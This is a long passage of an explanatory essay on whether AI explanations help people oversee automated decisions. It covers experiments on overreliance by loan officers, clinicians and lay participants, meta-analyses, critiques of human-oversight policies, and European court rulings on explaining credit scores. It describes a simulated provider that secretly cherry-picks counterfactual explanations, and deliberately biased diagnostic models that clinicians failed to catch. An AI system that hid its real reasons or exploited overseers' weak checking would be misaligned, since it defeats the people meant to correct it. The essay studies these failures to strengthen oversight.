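Auditing the explanations themselves is much harder. Hinns and colleagues simulated a provider that secretly avoided counterfactuals involving sex, marital status or relationships, while claiming to choose those with the fewest changes. An auditor who had the provider's stated procedure found nothing wrong after checking ten people, but checking 100 revealed eight explanations that broke the stated rule. The average number of changes did not reliably reveal the manipulation either. In 25 of 100 comparisons, explanations that avoided the sensitive inputs needed fewer changes on average than those that could use any input. Even an auditor who reproduces every explanation cannot tell whether the provider tried other settings first and discarded the results.

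Hinns and colleagues therefore recommend that regulators and lenders agree, before anyone sees the results, on the explanation method, the rule for ranking explanations and the random numbers that start each search. A lender could then no longer pick a rule to suit a particular applicant.

An institution could still lobby for a rule that suited it in general, and even an honest rule could be a bad one. If every bank had to report the smallest change that an applicant could make, Anna and other people with false entries on their files would still receive the advice about debt. A better rule would also specify what the letter had to contain, including every recorded fact that lowered the score. That list might be long for a model with 130 inputs. The regulator would also have to specify the comparison group, because otherwise a bank could leave Anna's missed payment off the list by comparing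 her with people who also had one on record.

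## Whether explanations help human overseers catch AI errors

Even if a regulator fixed every detail of the letter that Anna receives, the loan officer at her bank could still approve a refusal that should be overturned. Institutions often respond to worries about automated decisions by pointing to a human overseer like this officer. They also show overseers explanations, hoping that a strange reason will alert them to a wrong output. Researchers can test this by choosing cases with known answers, making the AI wrong on some of them, and counting how many errors people catch with and without an explanation.

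### Agreement, accuracy and control

Overseers can fail through overreliance, but also by rejecting correct outputs, which researchers call underreliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies that measured such failures. It counts reliance on AI as appropriate only if people can tell right advice from wrong and act on the difference.

Suppose a loan officer reviews 100 recommendations to lend or refuse, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong. Because there are only two options, rejecting a wrong recommendation always produces the right decision.

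| | Right outputs followed (of 80) | Wrong outputs followed (of 20) | Agreement with the AI | Correct decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 64 | 10 | 74% | 74 |
| Explanation that persuades | 76 | 18 | 94% | 78 |
| Explanation that helps the officer check | 72 | 4 | 76% | 88 |
| Officer who approves everything | 80 | 20 | 100% | 80 |

The persuasive explanation raises agreement with the AI by 20 percentage points and adds four correct decisions, but the officer now catches only two errors instead of ten. A bank that tracked accuracy alone would conclude that the explanation had improved oversight, although accepting every AI recommendation would have produced two more correct decisions. Only the explanation that helps with checking gives the bank a reason to employ the officer, even though it hardly changes agreement.

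An officer's agreement with the AI also doesn't show what he would have decided alone. If he would have refused an applicant anyway, the AI's advice didn't change his decision. Most of the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed therefore ask people for a decision, then show them the AI's advice and let them revise. Trust ratings don't show whether an officer relies on the AI either, since an officer with a long queue may follow a system he distrusts.

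### Better with good advice, worse with bad

Some experiments that report gains from explanations could not have detected overreliance. For example, the pilot in *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* included only cases in which the AI's advice was correct, so anything that made clinicians more willing to follow the advice would have raised their accuracy.

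Other experiments included wrong advice but used an AI that was much better than the people. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) found this gap in every earlier study it compared. In one, people estimating house prices were off by $331,000 on average, the AI by $200,000 and people using the AI by $232,000. Explanations had helped people get closer to the AI's performance, but the AI alone was still more accurate.

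Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and AI were about equally good. Participants judged whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or answered logic questions from the LSAT. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions. Some participants worked alone, some saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation highlighted words or phrases that supported the answer, and for the LSAT it was a short written argument. Each group had about 100 people. The researchers paid a bonus for accuracy that nobody could earn by just copying the AI.

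On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time. When they saw the AI's answer and confidence, they reached 89%, better than people or the AI could do alone. When they also saw an explanation of the AI's answer, they were right 88% of the time. Explanations made no significant difference to overall accuracy on the other two tasks either.

This flat average combined two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the LSAT, people with explanations did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong. But with books, explanations improved people's accuracy even when the AI was wrong. Most of the AI's mistakes about books were on examples that people working alone found easy, and Bansal and colleagues suspect that participants noticed a few obvious mistakes and became more careful.

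The researchers also tried to give people a reason to doubt the AI when it was unsure, by highlighting the best evidence for the opposite answer as well as for the AI's. People then agreed with the AI less often in these cases, as the researchers had hoped. But they still had to work out the right answer, and their accuracy did not significantly improve.

### Clinicians and a model that looked at bones

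Medical regulators had already assumed that explanations expose errors. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which oversees healthcare AI software, had asked developers to make a model's logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians could review it. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 states could do this.

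The clinicians read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused it. They assessed two patients without AI and six with it. For three of those six, the predictions came from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. Half of the clinicians also saw a heatmap, a coloured overlay marking the parts of the X-ray that had most influenced the model.

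The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one of the biased models, which predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. The model's heatmap highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density. This should have been an easy test for explanations, because the fault was crude and visible in the heatmap.

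Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%. The table shows how far it moved with each kind of help.

| What clinicians saw | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 |
| Standard model with heatmap | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 |
| Biased model with heatmap | −9.1 |

The heatmaps reduced the harm from the biased models by only 2.3 points, which was not statistically significant. The confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so heatmaps of this kind could still have a useful benefit, but they are very unlikely to undo the damage. A hospital that relied on them as its safeguard would still have been better off without the biased model.

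These participants were professionals doing a version of their own job, so boredom doesn't explain the failure. But using the heatmap was demanding. A clinician had to recognise that a bright patch on a collarbone meant the model was using irrelevant information, discard the prediction, and then diagnose the patient from scratch. Sarah Jabbour said that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating.

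A smaller study of specialists found that image explanations added little benefit when the AI was generally helpful. According to the review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans alone, then with an AI prediction, then with a prediction and a map of the areas that influenced it. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and to 88.5% with the map, but the second increase was not statistically significant. The reviewers rated this study as having a low risk of bias, a rating they gave to only about one in six of the papers they examined.

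### When checking costs less than doing the work

Many researchers attributed these results to people naturally avoiding mental effort and treating any explanation as a sign of competence. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) proposed that people instead weigh the effort of checking the AI's answer against the likely benefit. If reading an explanation takes as much work as solving the problem, people have no new reason to check, so overreliance should fall only when an explanation makes checking much easier.

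Participants in the experiment had to say which of a maze's four exits could be reached from the start. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. In some conditions, the screen also highlighted the AI's route. When the AI was wrong, that route passed through a wall, so anyone who followed it carefully could see the mistake.

Explanations made no difference to overreliance on small mazes, because people could easily solve these themselves, and had no clear effect on medium mazes. On the largest mazes, with 50 rows and 50 columns, people who saw the highlighted route followed wrong suggestions less often and were more accurate overall. Written directions ("left, up, right") did not have this benefit, although they contained the same information as the highlighted route.

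An example with invented times shows how this pattern follows from the account. Suppose a mistake is as bad for a participant as 15 minutes of effort, and that solving the task or checking the AI's answer always gives the right answer. The AI is wrong one time in five, so accepting its answer without checking is, on average, as bad as 0.2 × 15 = 3 minutes of effort.

| Maze | Accepting the answer | Solving the maze | Checking the explanation | Cheapest choice |
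|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, highlighted route | 3 | 1 | 1 | Solving or checking |
| Large, no explanation | 3 | 10 | – | Accepting |
| Large, written directions | 3 | 10 | 8 | Accepting |
| Large, highlighted route | 3 | 10 | 2 | Checking |

If a mistake wasted as much as 50 minutes, accepting the AI's suggestion unchecked would lose 10 minutes on average, and even the written directions would be worth checking. The real experiments also supported this part of the account, as overreliance fell when Vasconcelos and colleagues raised the bonus for each correct answer from one cent to 50 cents. In another condition, the route changed colour after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version followed a wrong suggestion.

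By the same arithmetic, the more reliable a system becomes, the less reason an overseer has to look for its remaining errors. If the AI in the invented example were wrong only one time in 20, an overseer who accepted its answer would lose 0.75 minutes on average, so spending two minutes on the highlighted route would no longer be worthwhile.

Whether a check is worthwhile also depends on who a mistake harms. A wrongful refusal may force Anna to give up her plans and lose the bank some interest, but it usually doesn't affect the loan officer. If he has 60 files to clear by five o'clock, half an hour on the phone to another lender is a lot of time. It may therefore be sensible for him to approve refusals that the applicants would badly want him to check.

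Explanations are also unusually easy to check in mazes. An unbroken route to an exit proves that the exit is right, while a route through a wall rules out only that route. By contrast, Anna's feature attribution shows the officer that a missed payment took three points off her score, but not whether she missed it. To find out, he would still have to contact the original lender, as he would without the attribution. Anna can check with almost no effort, which is a reason to send her the explanation even if it doesn't help him.

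An attribution can make checking easy when the fault lies in the model's rule. If the bank's model took off nine points for a postcode, the officer could object without investigating anything. But the biased X-ray models had a fault of roughly this sort, and heatmaps did little to help clinicians catch it. Spotting a bad reason is easy only for someone who can understand the explanation and is free to reject the output without redoing all the work.

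### Making people think first

Another approach keeps the explanation the same but changes when people see it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, borrowed "cognitive forcing" from medicine, where checklists and diagnostic time-outs interrupt a doctor's first impression. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that contained less. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

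In the ordinary versions, people immediately saw the AI's suggestion with an explanation of how much carbohydrate each replacement would cut and how similar it would taste. In the forcing versions, they had to make their own choice, wait 30 seconds, or click a button before seeing the suggestion. When the AI had picked the wrong ingredient, people followed it 64% of the time in the ordinary versions and 48% of the time in the forcing versions.

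Forcing helped, but people without any AI did much better on the meals the AI got wrong. They found the right ingredient 49% of the time, against 27% with forcing and 8% with ordinary explanations. Across all the meals, however, people with AI did better than people without it, and forcing made no significant difference to their accuracy. The experiment had no group that saw suggestions without explanations, so it can't show how much of the overreliance the explanations caused.

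People also tended to prefer and trust the designs with which they caught fewer errors. A bank that chose its software by asking loan officers which version they liked might therefore pick the one with which they would catch the fewest errors. Forcing made both people who enjoy demanding mental work and people who don't better at finding the right ingredient to remove, but only the first group improved significantly on the complete task.

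### Showing overseers the evidence

Language models make overreliance harder to measure. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) points out that a written answer can be partly right, so accepting all of it and rejecting all of it may both be mistakes. Invented facts can also appear in the same fluent, confident style as true ones, which removes a clue that people use to judge one another.

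In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) avoided the first difficulty by having a language model give a simple true-or-false verdict on claims taken from fact-checking websites. One claim was that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build. Each of the 208 participants assessed eight verdicts, four of them wrong, and had five minutes for each to decide whether to use it or do more research.

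Everyone saw how certain the model was and could open the two documents it had based its verdict on. One group also read the model's reasons for the verdict, and another read why the model was more or less certain, for instance because the documents contradicted each other. The third group instead read a sentence that only restated the verdict and the certainty.

| Explanation | Used right verdicts | Used wrong verdicts | Opened all the evidence |
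|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% | 83% |
| Reasons for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 57% |
| Reasons for the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 55% |

The groups did not differ statistically significantly in how often they used the verdicts. In each group, people were 37 to 39 percentage points more likely to use a right verdict than a wrong one, so explanations did not noticeably improve their ability to tell the two apart. People still rated the reasons for the verdict as more useful than the bare restatement.

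Participants who had explanations were much less likely to open all the evidence, apparently because the explanation often seemed to be enough. They did not follow significantly more wrong verdicts, so reading less may have been an efficient use of their time, but it also made their check depend more on the model's own summary. Some participants said they could find errors by comparing an explanation with the documents, which requires opening the documents.

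Across the three groups, participants said they had used the evidence in 68% of decisions, more often than anything else on the screen. Almost two thirds opened both documents for every claim, whereas only 10% to 28% of people in earlier studies clicked on links to outside sources. Putting the evidence one click away, next to the verdict, may have made it easy enough to check. The study can't measure how many errors the evidence prevented, because every group had it.

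The setting is also favourable in other ways. The researchers chose two relevant documents for each claim and told participants that they were reasonably reliable. The model, Qwen2.5-14B, is small enough to run locally and far behind the best systems of 2026, whose mistakes may be harder to spot. "Do more research" was also an easy answer to choose because participants didn't have to do the research. Even so, people used more than a third of the wrong verdicts.

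For Anna's loan officer, the equivalent of a document would be the original lender's record of the missed payment, shown next to the refusal. The officer could spot the mistake in seconds if the name or account number on the record didn't match Anna's. Even a completely faithful description of the model's reasoning would not make that possible.

### What the meta-analyses found

Individual experiments use different tasks and people, so their results are hard to compare. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It expressed each result as the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary. If the standard deviation is ten points, for example, an effect of 0.64 is a gain of 6.4 points.

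People working with AI did better than people working alone (average effect size 0.64), but worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone (0.23). Neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence had a significant effect on either comparison. Vaccaro and colleagues suggested that researchers might put less effort into these features and more into dividing the work between people and AI.

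Whether people or the AI performed better alone mattered much more. When people were better, the combination outperformed them by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. In one set of experiments using the same interface, people identified birds correctly 81% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to overrule the AI.

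Newer results look better for explanations at first. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and combine 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI, as of 26 October 2026. The overall results were similar to earlier ones. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53, but fell short of the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35. This time, however, people gained more from AI when it gave an explanation.

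The finding concerns gains over people working alone, which people can make by following a superior AI more obediently, so it is not yet evidence that explanations help them catch errors. In the invented table of loan decisions, the officer with the persuasive explanation also gained four correct decisions while catching fewer errors. The comparison is also exploratory. Studies that included explanations may have differed in other ways, such as the task or the participants, and Vaccaro and colleagues warn against drawing causal conclusions from the comparison.

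The experiments support a modest role for explanations in oversight. Explanations can help when they make an error visible and the error is easy to confirm. They often fail when checking means redoing the work, and in several experiments they made wrong outputs more convincing. The hiring experiment by Hunsicker and colleagues fits this pattern because participants still had to judge the whole CV to know what the score should have been, and the charts kept them closer to scores that were far too low.

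### A reviewer who cannot review

Ben Green, who studies the use of algorithms in government, argues that this weakness has political consequences. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies that require some form of human oversight. Some restrict decisions made entirely by software, some require that officials be free to overrule the software, and some require that people contribute meaningfully to the decision. Green questions whether anyone can make such a contribution.

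He argues first that people generally can't do what these policies expect of them, because they can't reliably judge the quality of an algorithm's outputs or correct its mistakes. He then argues that the policies nevertheless make flawed algorithms acceptable. A legislature that would never let software stop a family's benefits on its own may allow it if an official has to approve each case. The agency gets its system, the supplier can say that the software only advises, and when something goes wrong, attention turns to the official who approved the decision.

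Suppose a system would wrongly stop payments to 1,000 families a year. If officials followed 64% of the wrong outputs, as people did with ordinary explanations in the meals experiment, 640 families would still lose their money. Preventing the other 360 errors is worth something. But if the legislature would have rejected the software without the promise of oversight, that promise helped cause the 640 errors that remain.

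Whether those families are worse off than before depends on what the software replaced. If officials working alone had wrongly stopped 900 payments a year, the new arrangement would be an improvement, but if they had stopped 300, it would be much worse. Green's argument shows that an official's presence is no evidence that a system is safe, and that somebody has to compare the results with and without the software. It doesn't show that every such system does harm.

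Explanations can strengthen the illusion of human control. An agency that gives its officials a list of reasons for every output appears to have equipped them to disagree, even if the list doesn't help them find errors. In that case, the list mostly makes their approval look better informed. Kozlovski's personnel manager, who signs off a biased rejection, would be no more able to answer for it after reading an explanation that left out the bias.

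Green would replace trust in individual reviewers with what he calls institutional oversight. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public could then review and approve the plan democratically. This resembles Pamuk's case for justifying whole systems, but Green also requires the agency to show evidence that its safeguard works.

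### Training, time and authority

Defenders of human oversight can reply that the experiments mostly test people in poor conditions for oversight. A participant who is new to the system, earns a few dollars and knows nothing about the case is in a very different position from a trained official with a day to investigate. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices. In the 2026 meta-analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found that paid online workers tended to benefit less from AI than other participants.

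How much people over-rely on AI depends partly on the conditions they work under. Higher rewards reduced overreliance in the maze tasks, and making people think first reduced it in the meal tasks. Outside the laboratory, child welfare staff in Allegheny County also made a difference by distrusting their tool's predictions. The first step of Green's argument is therefore too strong if he means that people can never oversee AI effectively.

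Professional training isn't enough, however, since the clinicians who followed the biased X-ray models had plenty of it. They may have needed training in how the model tends to fail and what its explanations look like when it does. The maze experiments included a practice phase in which people learned after each answer whether the AI had been right. Few overseers get this feedback at work. A loan officer who approves a wrongful refusal will probably never find out, because nobody learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

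Training also has to keep up with two trends. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that people who let AI think for them may gradually lose the skills they need to check it. As models improve, more overseers will also be supervising systems that outperform them on average, and in that situation human involvement tended to lower accuracy.

One way to avoid the second problem is to stop asking overseers to repeat the AI's work. The loan officer is unlikely to predict defaults better than the bank's model from the same four numbers. But he can ask Anna about her nursing contract, look at the original payment record, and judge whether hers is the kind of case the model was built for. In their 2026 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found that when people and AI did different parts of a task, the gains were larger, both over people alone and over whichever of the two did better alone. Like the result on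 explanations, this is an association, not proof of a cause, but blind agreement can't explain the gain here because it was also measured against the better performer.

These experiments test authority less than any other condition. Participants could reject the AI's advice without annoying a manager, missing a target or writing a report. An official who rejects it may have to do all three, but can approve it with one click. If only disagreement requires a written reason, the rules encourage overreliance. An institution could require a sentence of justification for either choice, protect staff who overrule the system in good faith, and let them pause its use when they see the same error repeatedly.

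Any institution that claims to have provided these conditions could test whether they work. Anna's bank could slip 50 test files into its officers' normal queue each month, some with a false missed payment and a matching explanation, and some with sound refusals. It could then publish how many false entries the officers caught and how many sound refusals they reversed. It could also show one group the feature attribution, another the original payment record and a third neither. If officers upheld 18 out of 20 wrongful refusals whatever they were shown, the bank could no longer tell Anna that somebody had checked the decision.

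## Whether legal rights to an explanation shift power

Few banks will voluntarily run a test like that, or send Anna a letter that helps her argue with them, so a lot depends on what the law can require. Lawyers argued for years about whether the GDPR, the main statute in the European Union, contained a right to an explanation, until the EU's Court of Justice largely settled the matter in two cases about credit scores. In 2026, national courts were still working out who can use the right and how much a company has to reveal.

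### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. An institution may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, Article 22(3) entitles the person to have a human intervene, to give her point of view and to contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) lets her ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the decision's significance and likely consequences.

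The word "solely" gave companies a way to avoid explaining their decisions. SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau, is a private company that holds data on more than 68 million people (Huertas, *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms*) and sells scores to banks, shops and phone companies. When a refused applicant asked for the reason, the bank could point to SCHUFA, and SCHUFA could reply that it had only supplied a probability and the bank had decided. Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* ("transparency only when it hurts"), calls this organised irresponsibility.

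In case C-634/21, decided on 7 December 2023, the Court of Justice held that a credit bureau makes an automated decision when it calculates a score that a lender relies on heavily in deciding whether to offer a contract. Had it ruled otherwise, the bureau would have owed people no explanation, and the lender could not have given them one because it didn't know how the bureau had calculated the score.

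The ruling extended the duty to explain and also limited the legal grounds for some credit scoring. Companies often cite a legitimate interest as their ground for processing personal data. Helbing, in *CJEU, judgment of 7 December 2023, C-634/21, SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)*, points out that this ground doesn't authorise automated decisions under Article 22. A bureau whose scores count as decisions therefore needs one of the three exceptions, and without one its scoring is unlawful however well it explains the results.

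Anna would have some useful rights even if a person had made the decision. Article 15 also lets people obtain a copy of the data an organisation holds about them, and Article 16 lets them have inaccurate data corrected. These rights could be enough to get the false entry removed from her file, but she would first have to think of asking for the file.

### A phone contract for ten euros a month

The second case, C-203/22, began when an Austrian mobile operator refused a contract to a woman called CK in the court papers. The credit bureau Dun & Bradstreet had used an automated assessment to judge her unable to afford €10 a month. Langenbucher and Bauer (2025) report in *Explaining credit scores* that when she asked the bureau for her score, it sent her one that showed excellent creditworthiness. That score gave her little basis for contesting the refusal. The bureau refused to say more because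 the details were trade secrets.

An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought CK should get, among other things, the personal data behind each input, the value the bureau had given her on each one, the formula, and the ranges of raw data that the bureau treated as equivalent. The expert also wanted the bureau to list other people it had scored under the same rules, which would have let CK compare her treatment with theirs.

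On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice required less disclosure than the expert had called for but much more than the bureau had offered. The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. Neither a complicated formula nor a description of every step meets this standard, because most people could not follow either. The Court reasoned that people need the explanation to exercise their rights under Article 22(3) to give their point of view and contest the decision.

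The Court also suggested that a company could tell people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. This is close to the counterfactual explanation Wachter and colleagues proposed. Anna's bank could follow the suggestion by sending her the sentence about her debts, and she would learn nothing about the false entry. But the bank would still have to make clear which of her data it had used, and it couldn't do that properly without mentioning the missed payment. So the general duty would help her more than the Court's example of how to fulfil it.

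Langenbucher and Bauer see two weaknesses in the ruling. The Court treated the formula as too complicated for consumers, and so kept it from experts who could have audited the model or helped people to sue. The bureau can also select flattering counterfactuals with little risk of being caught, because only it can run the model. They propose that a neutral body, probably a regulator, examine the model itself and produce standardised explanations. This would stop a lender like Alice's from hiding the role of gender, unless the standardised explanations left out such factors.

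### The fall of the trade-secret defence

German credit bureaus used to be able to refuse to explain fully how they scored people. In 2014, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that SCHUFA did not have to explain its calculations comprehensively, and treated the formula as a trade secret. In June 2020, the data protection regulator in the state of Hesse similarly accepted that revealing the weights of particular factors would deprive SCHUFA of a competitive advantage, according to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*.

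In CK's case, the Court of Justice held that national law cannot have a general rule denying access whenever it would reveal a trade secret. A company that wants to withhold information must give it to a regulator or court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides what the person may see. The company can still win, but it no longer makes the decision. The person remains at a disadvantage in one respect, because she has to argue for the release of material she hasn't read.

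The Federal Court of Justice applied this approach to SCHUFA in four judgments on 21 October 2026. In the leading case, I ZR 227/25, a man had received a letter from SCHUFA in October 2023. *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes the letter's table of every score for him that SCHUFA had sent to businesses in the past year, with ratings for types of data such as past payment problems or the length of his credit history. In response to enquiries from one bank, SCHUFA had put the probability that he would meet his obligations as low as 2.13% and as high as 22.43%, and the letter did not explain the difference.

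The Higher Regional Court in Dresden had ordered SCHUFA to disclose the weights of the criteria that most influenced the scores and to explain how much the scores meant. SCHUFA appealed, and the federal judges set the order aside in all four cases. They sent the cases back to Dresden, where the claimants must rewrite their requests on both points, which the judges found too vague.

The judges' reasoning is much worse for SCHUFA than the result. If a score counts as an automated decision, SCHUFA must explain what criteria it used to reach each rating and how it weighed the types of data against one another, not just list data types with plus and minus signs. It must also address obvious puzzles, such as very different scores for the same person. The judges rejected the general claim that such explanations would reveal a protected algorithm. Rijo (2026), in *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret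 defence at Germany's top civil court*, reports that the legal reasoning is almost word for word the same in all four judgments, each at least 30 pages long.

However, the judges held that the GDPR gives people no right to information about a scoring model's scientific reliability. Anna could therefore find out that a missed payment had counted heavily against her, but the GDPR would not entitle her to learn from SCHUFA whether missed payments predict default. She would need this information to challenge the scoring rule instead of her record, and Pamuk wants institutions to justify such rules in public.

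### No explanation without a refusal

The federal judges ruled for SCHUFA because they rejected the Dresden judges' view that it didn't matter whether the scores had actually harmed the claimants. They held that a score significantly affects someone only if another company relies heavily on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. People who only want to know how SCHUFA rates them can't demand a full explanation.

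This affects the "base score" that SCHUFA gives consumers on request, which was 20.22% for the man in the leading case. SCHUFA says it calculates this score only to inform people and never sends it to businesses. If the Dresden court finds this is true, SCHUFA won't have to explain the score to consumers. This matters because, as CK's experience shows, the score a bureau gives a consumer can differ greatly from the one a business acts on.

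Rejected applicants used to find it very hard to prove that a score had caused a refusal, since banks rarely show them their internal files. Six higher regional courts had demanded more proof than the federal judges now think reasonable. Under the new test, a claimant has to show that SCHUFA sent a score to a company and that the company, or an affiliated one, made an unfavourable decision at around the same time. The court then presumes that the score was decisive unless SCHUFA casts doubt on this.

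The presumption will sometimes be wrong, such as when a bank receives a score but refuses the applicant because she lied about her job. SCHUFA then has to do little more than explain a score, whereas the opposite mistake leaves a refused applicant with no explanation. SCHUFA can also get evidence more easily than the applicant, because the bank is its customer. It could try to show, for example, that the bank had lent to 300 of the last 1,000 people with equally bad scores.

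Hubrig welcomes the presumption but thinks the judgments damage the right of access as a whole. In her view, a right that should let citizens examine the systems that govern their lives has become a way of limiting harm after it has happened. Her objection is fair if explanations matter because they help people plan. Vredenburgh wants people to know the rules before a decision so that they can prepare. Somebody about to give up a rented flat to buy a home, for example, needs to understand her score before a bank turns her down. The buyer can still see her data in advance, and a bureau may choose to publish its criteria, but she can't make it tell her how it weighs them.

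Austria's Supreme Administrative Court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), took the same basic position in June 2026, in the case of a man whose credit score a mail-order company had looked up in April 2019. The company could automatically refuse to let customers pay by invoice or in instalments if their scores were too low. A lower court had held that this possibility entitled him to an explanation. The credit bureau's lawyers argued that the bureau did not owe him one merely because it might "somehow, somewhere, sometime" have contributed to a decision. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof agreed that there had to be a concrete decision, and overturned the ruling because nobody had established whether there had been one.

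The Austrian judgment doesn't mention a presumption like the German one, so a claimant there may have to prove more. It also shows how slowly the right can work. The man first asked for his data in April 2021, and more than five years later he still had no enforceable right to an explanation of a score from 2019.

### What the score would have been without each fact

In April 2025, a lower court in Bavaria, Germany, issued a more precise kind of order (LG Bayreuth, 2025). It told a credit bureau to state, for each piece of data used about a woman, what her score would have been without it. If several similar entries made no difference individually, the bureau had to leave them out together and report the result.

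Anna would benefit from an order like this, because she would see at once that the missed payment alone had lost her the loan. The rule about similar entries is sensible too. Suppose a bank took off six points for any record of missed payments, however many there were, and Anna's file contained two false ones. Deleting only one would leave her score at 56, which would suggest that neither mattered, but deleting both would raise it to 62.

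The order's meaning is less clear for facts that everybody has. If the bank left out Anna's income by setting it to zero, her score would fall to 41, but if it used the average income of £38,000, her score would rise to 60 and she would get the loan. The bank could describe either number as her score without her income. Such an order works best for entries that could be absent, such as a default or a court judgment, which are also the entries most likely to belong to somebody else.

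### What counts as human involvement

Under the GDPR, a bank can avoid the duty to explain automated decisions if a person really makes the decision. European data protection regulators say in their guidelines that this person must have the authority and competence to change the result. But in many of the experiments on human overseers, people with that authority did not always use it.

In the two SCHUFA rulings, the judges looked at what happens in practice. In the German case, SCHUFA's side could point out that banking law requires banks to assess creditworthiness themselves. The judges replied that this duty is no evidence of how much weight the score actually has. The same reasoning seems to apply to Anna's loan officer. If he reviewed 500 refusals last year and changed two, his formal power to override the model would not establish that he made the decisions.

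Even those figures would be ambiguous. If the model was nearly always right, an officer who checked every file carefully might also change only two refusals. A court would need to know what he looked at, how long he spent and whether he ever contacted another lender.

The UK wrote a test of this kind into its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Since February 2026, a decision has counted as based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision depended on profiling. Ministers can make regulations about which kinds of involvement count. British courts may take account of the two European rulings on credit scores, but don't have to follow them.

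When a right to an explanation depends on how much humans are involved in a decision, a bank that gives its officers more real influence may owe applicants less explanation, even if the model still shapes most of the decisions. Two newer European laws avoid this problem by using a different test.

### Five laws compared

The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive, which has applied since 20 November 2026, covers creditworthiness assessments that involve automated processing, even if a person also takes part. SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) credits Górski with noticing that this condition is much easier to meet than the GDPR's, which requires a decision to be based "solely" on automated processing. An applicant can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. She can also give her point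 of view and ask the lender to review both the assessment and the decision. A lender that refuses her must tell her so and, if it used automated processing, tell her that she can ask for a human assessment.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of decisions based on the output of certain high-risk systems, including those used in hiring, insurance and public services. They can ask the organisation responsible for the decision to explain what part the system played and what the decision's main elements were. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person believes harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. Górski concludes that it adds nothing for credit applicants, who already have that right under the Consumer Credit Directive. It should matter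 more to a job applicant if a manager rejected her on a system's advice, because the GDPR might not cover her.

People may have to wait to use the right to an explanation in Article 86 of the EU's AI Act. A 2026 amendment postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 at the earliest, according to the National Law Review's July 2026 article *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, so it is arguable whether people can already rely on it.

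American credit law is decades older and in some ways more demanding. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender must notify a rejected applicant within 30 days of receiving her complete application. It must either state the specific principal reasons or tell her she can ask for them. The reasons must be ones the lender actually considered, and it can't just say her score was too low. It need not explain how or why each reason counted against her. If the lender relied on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires it to name the bureau and tell her she can get a free copy and dispute any errors. After a dispute, the bureau normally has 30 days to investigate.

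| Law | Who has to act first | What the institution owes | What review follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | The person asks | The data used, and the procedure and principles applied | Usually a human review, if she contests the decision |
| Consumer Credit Directive | The lender reports the refusal, then the applicant asks | The logic and risks of the automated assessment, and its effect on the decision | The lender's own review, if she asks |
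| AI Act, Article 86 | The person asks | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | None under this article |
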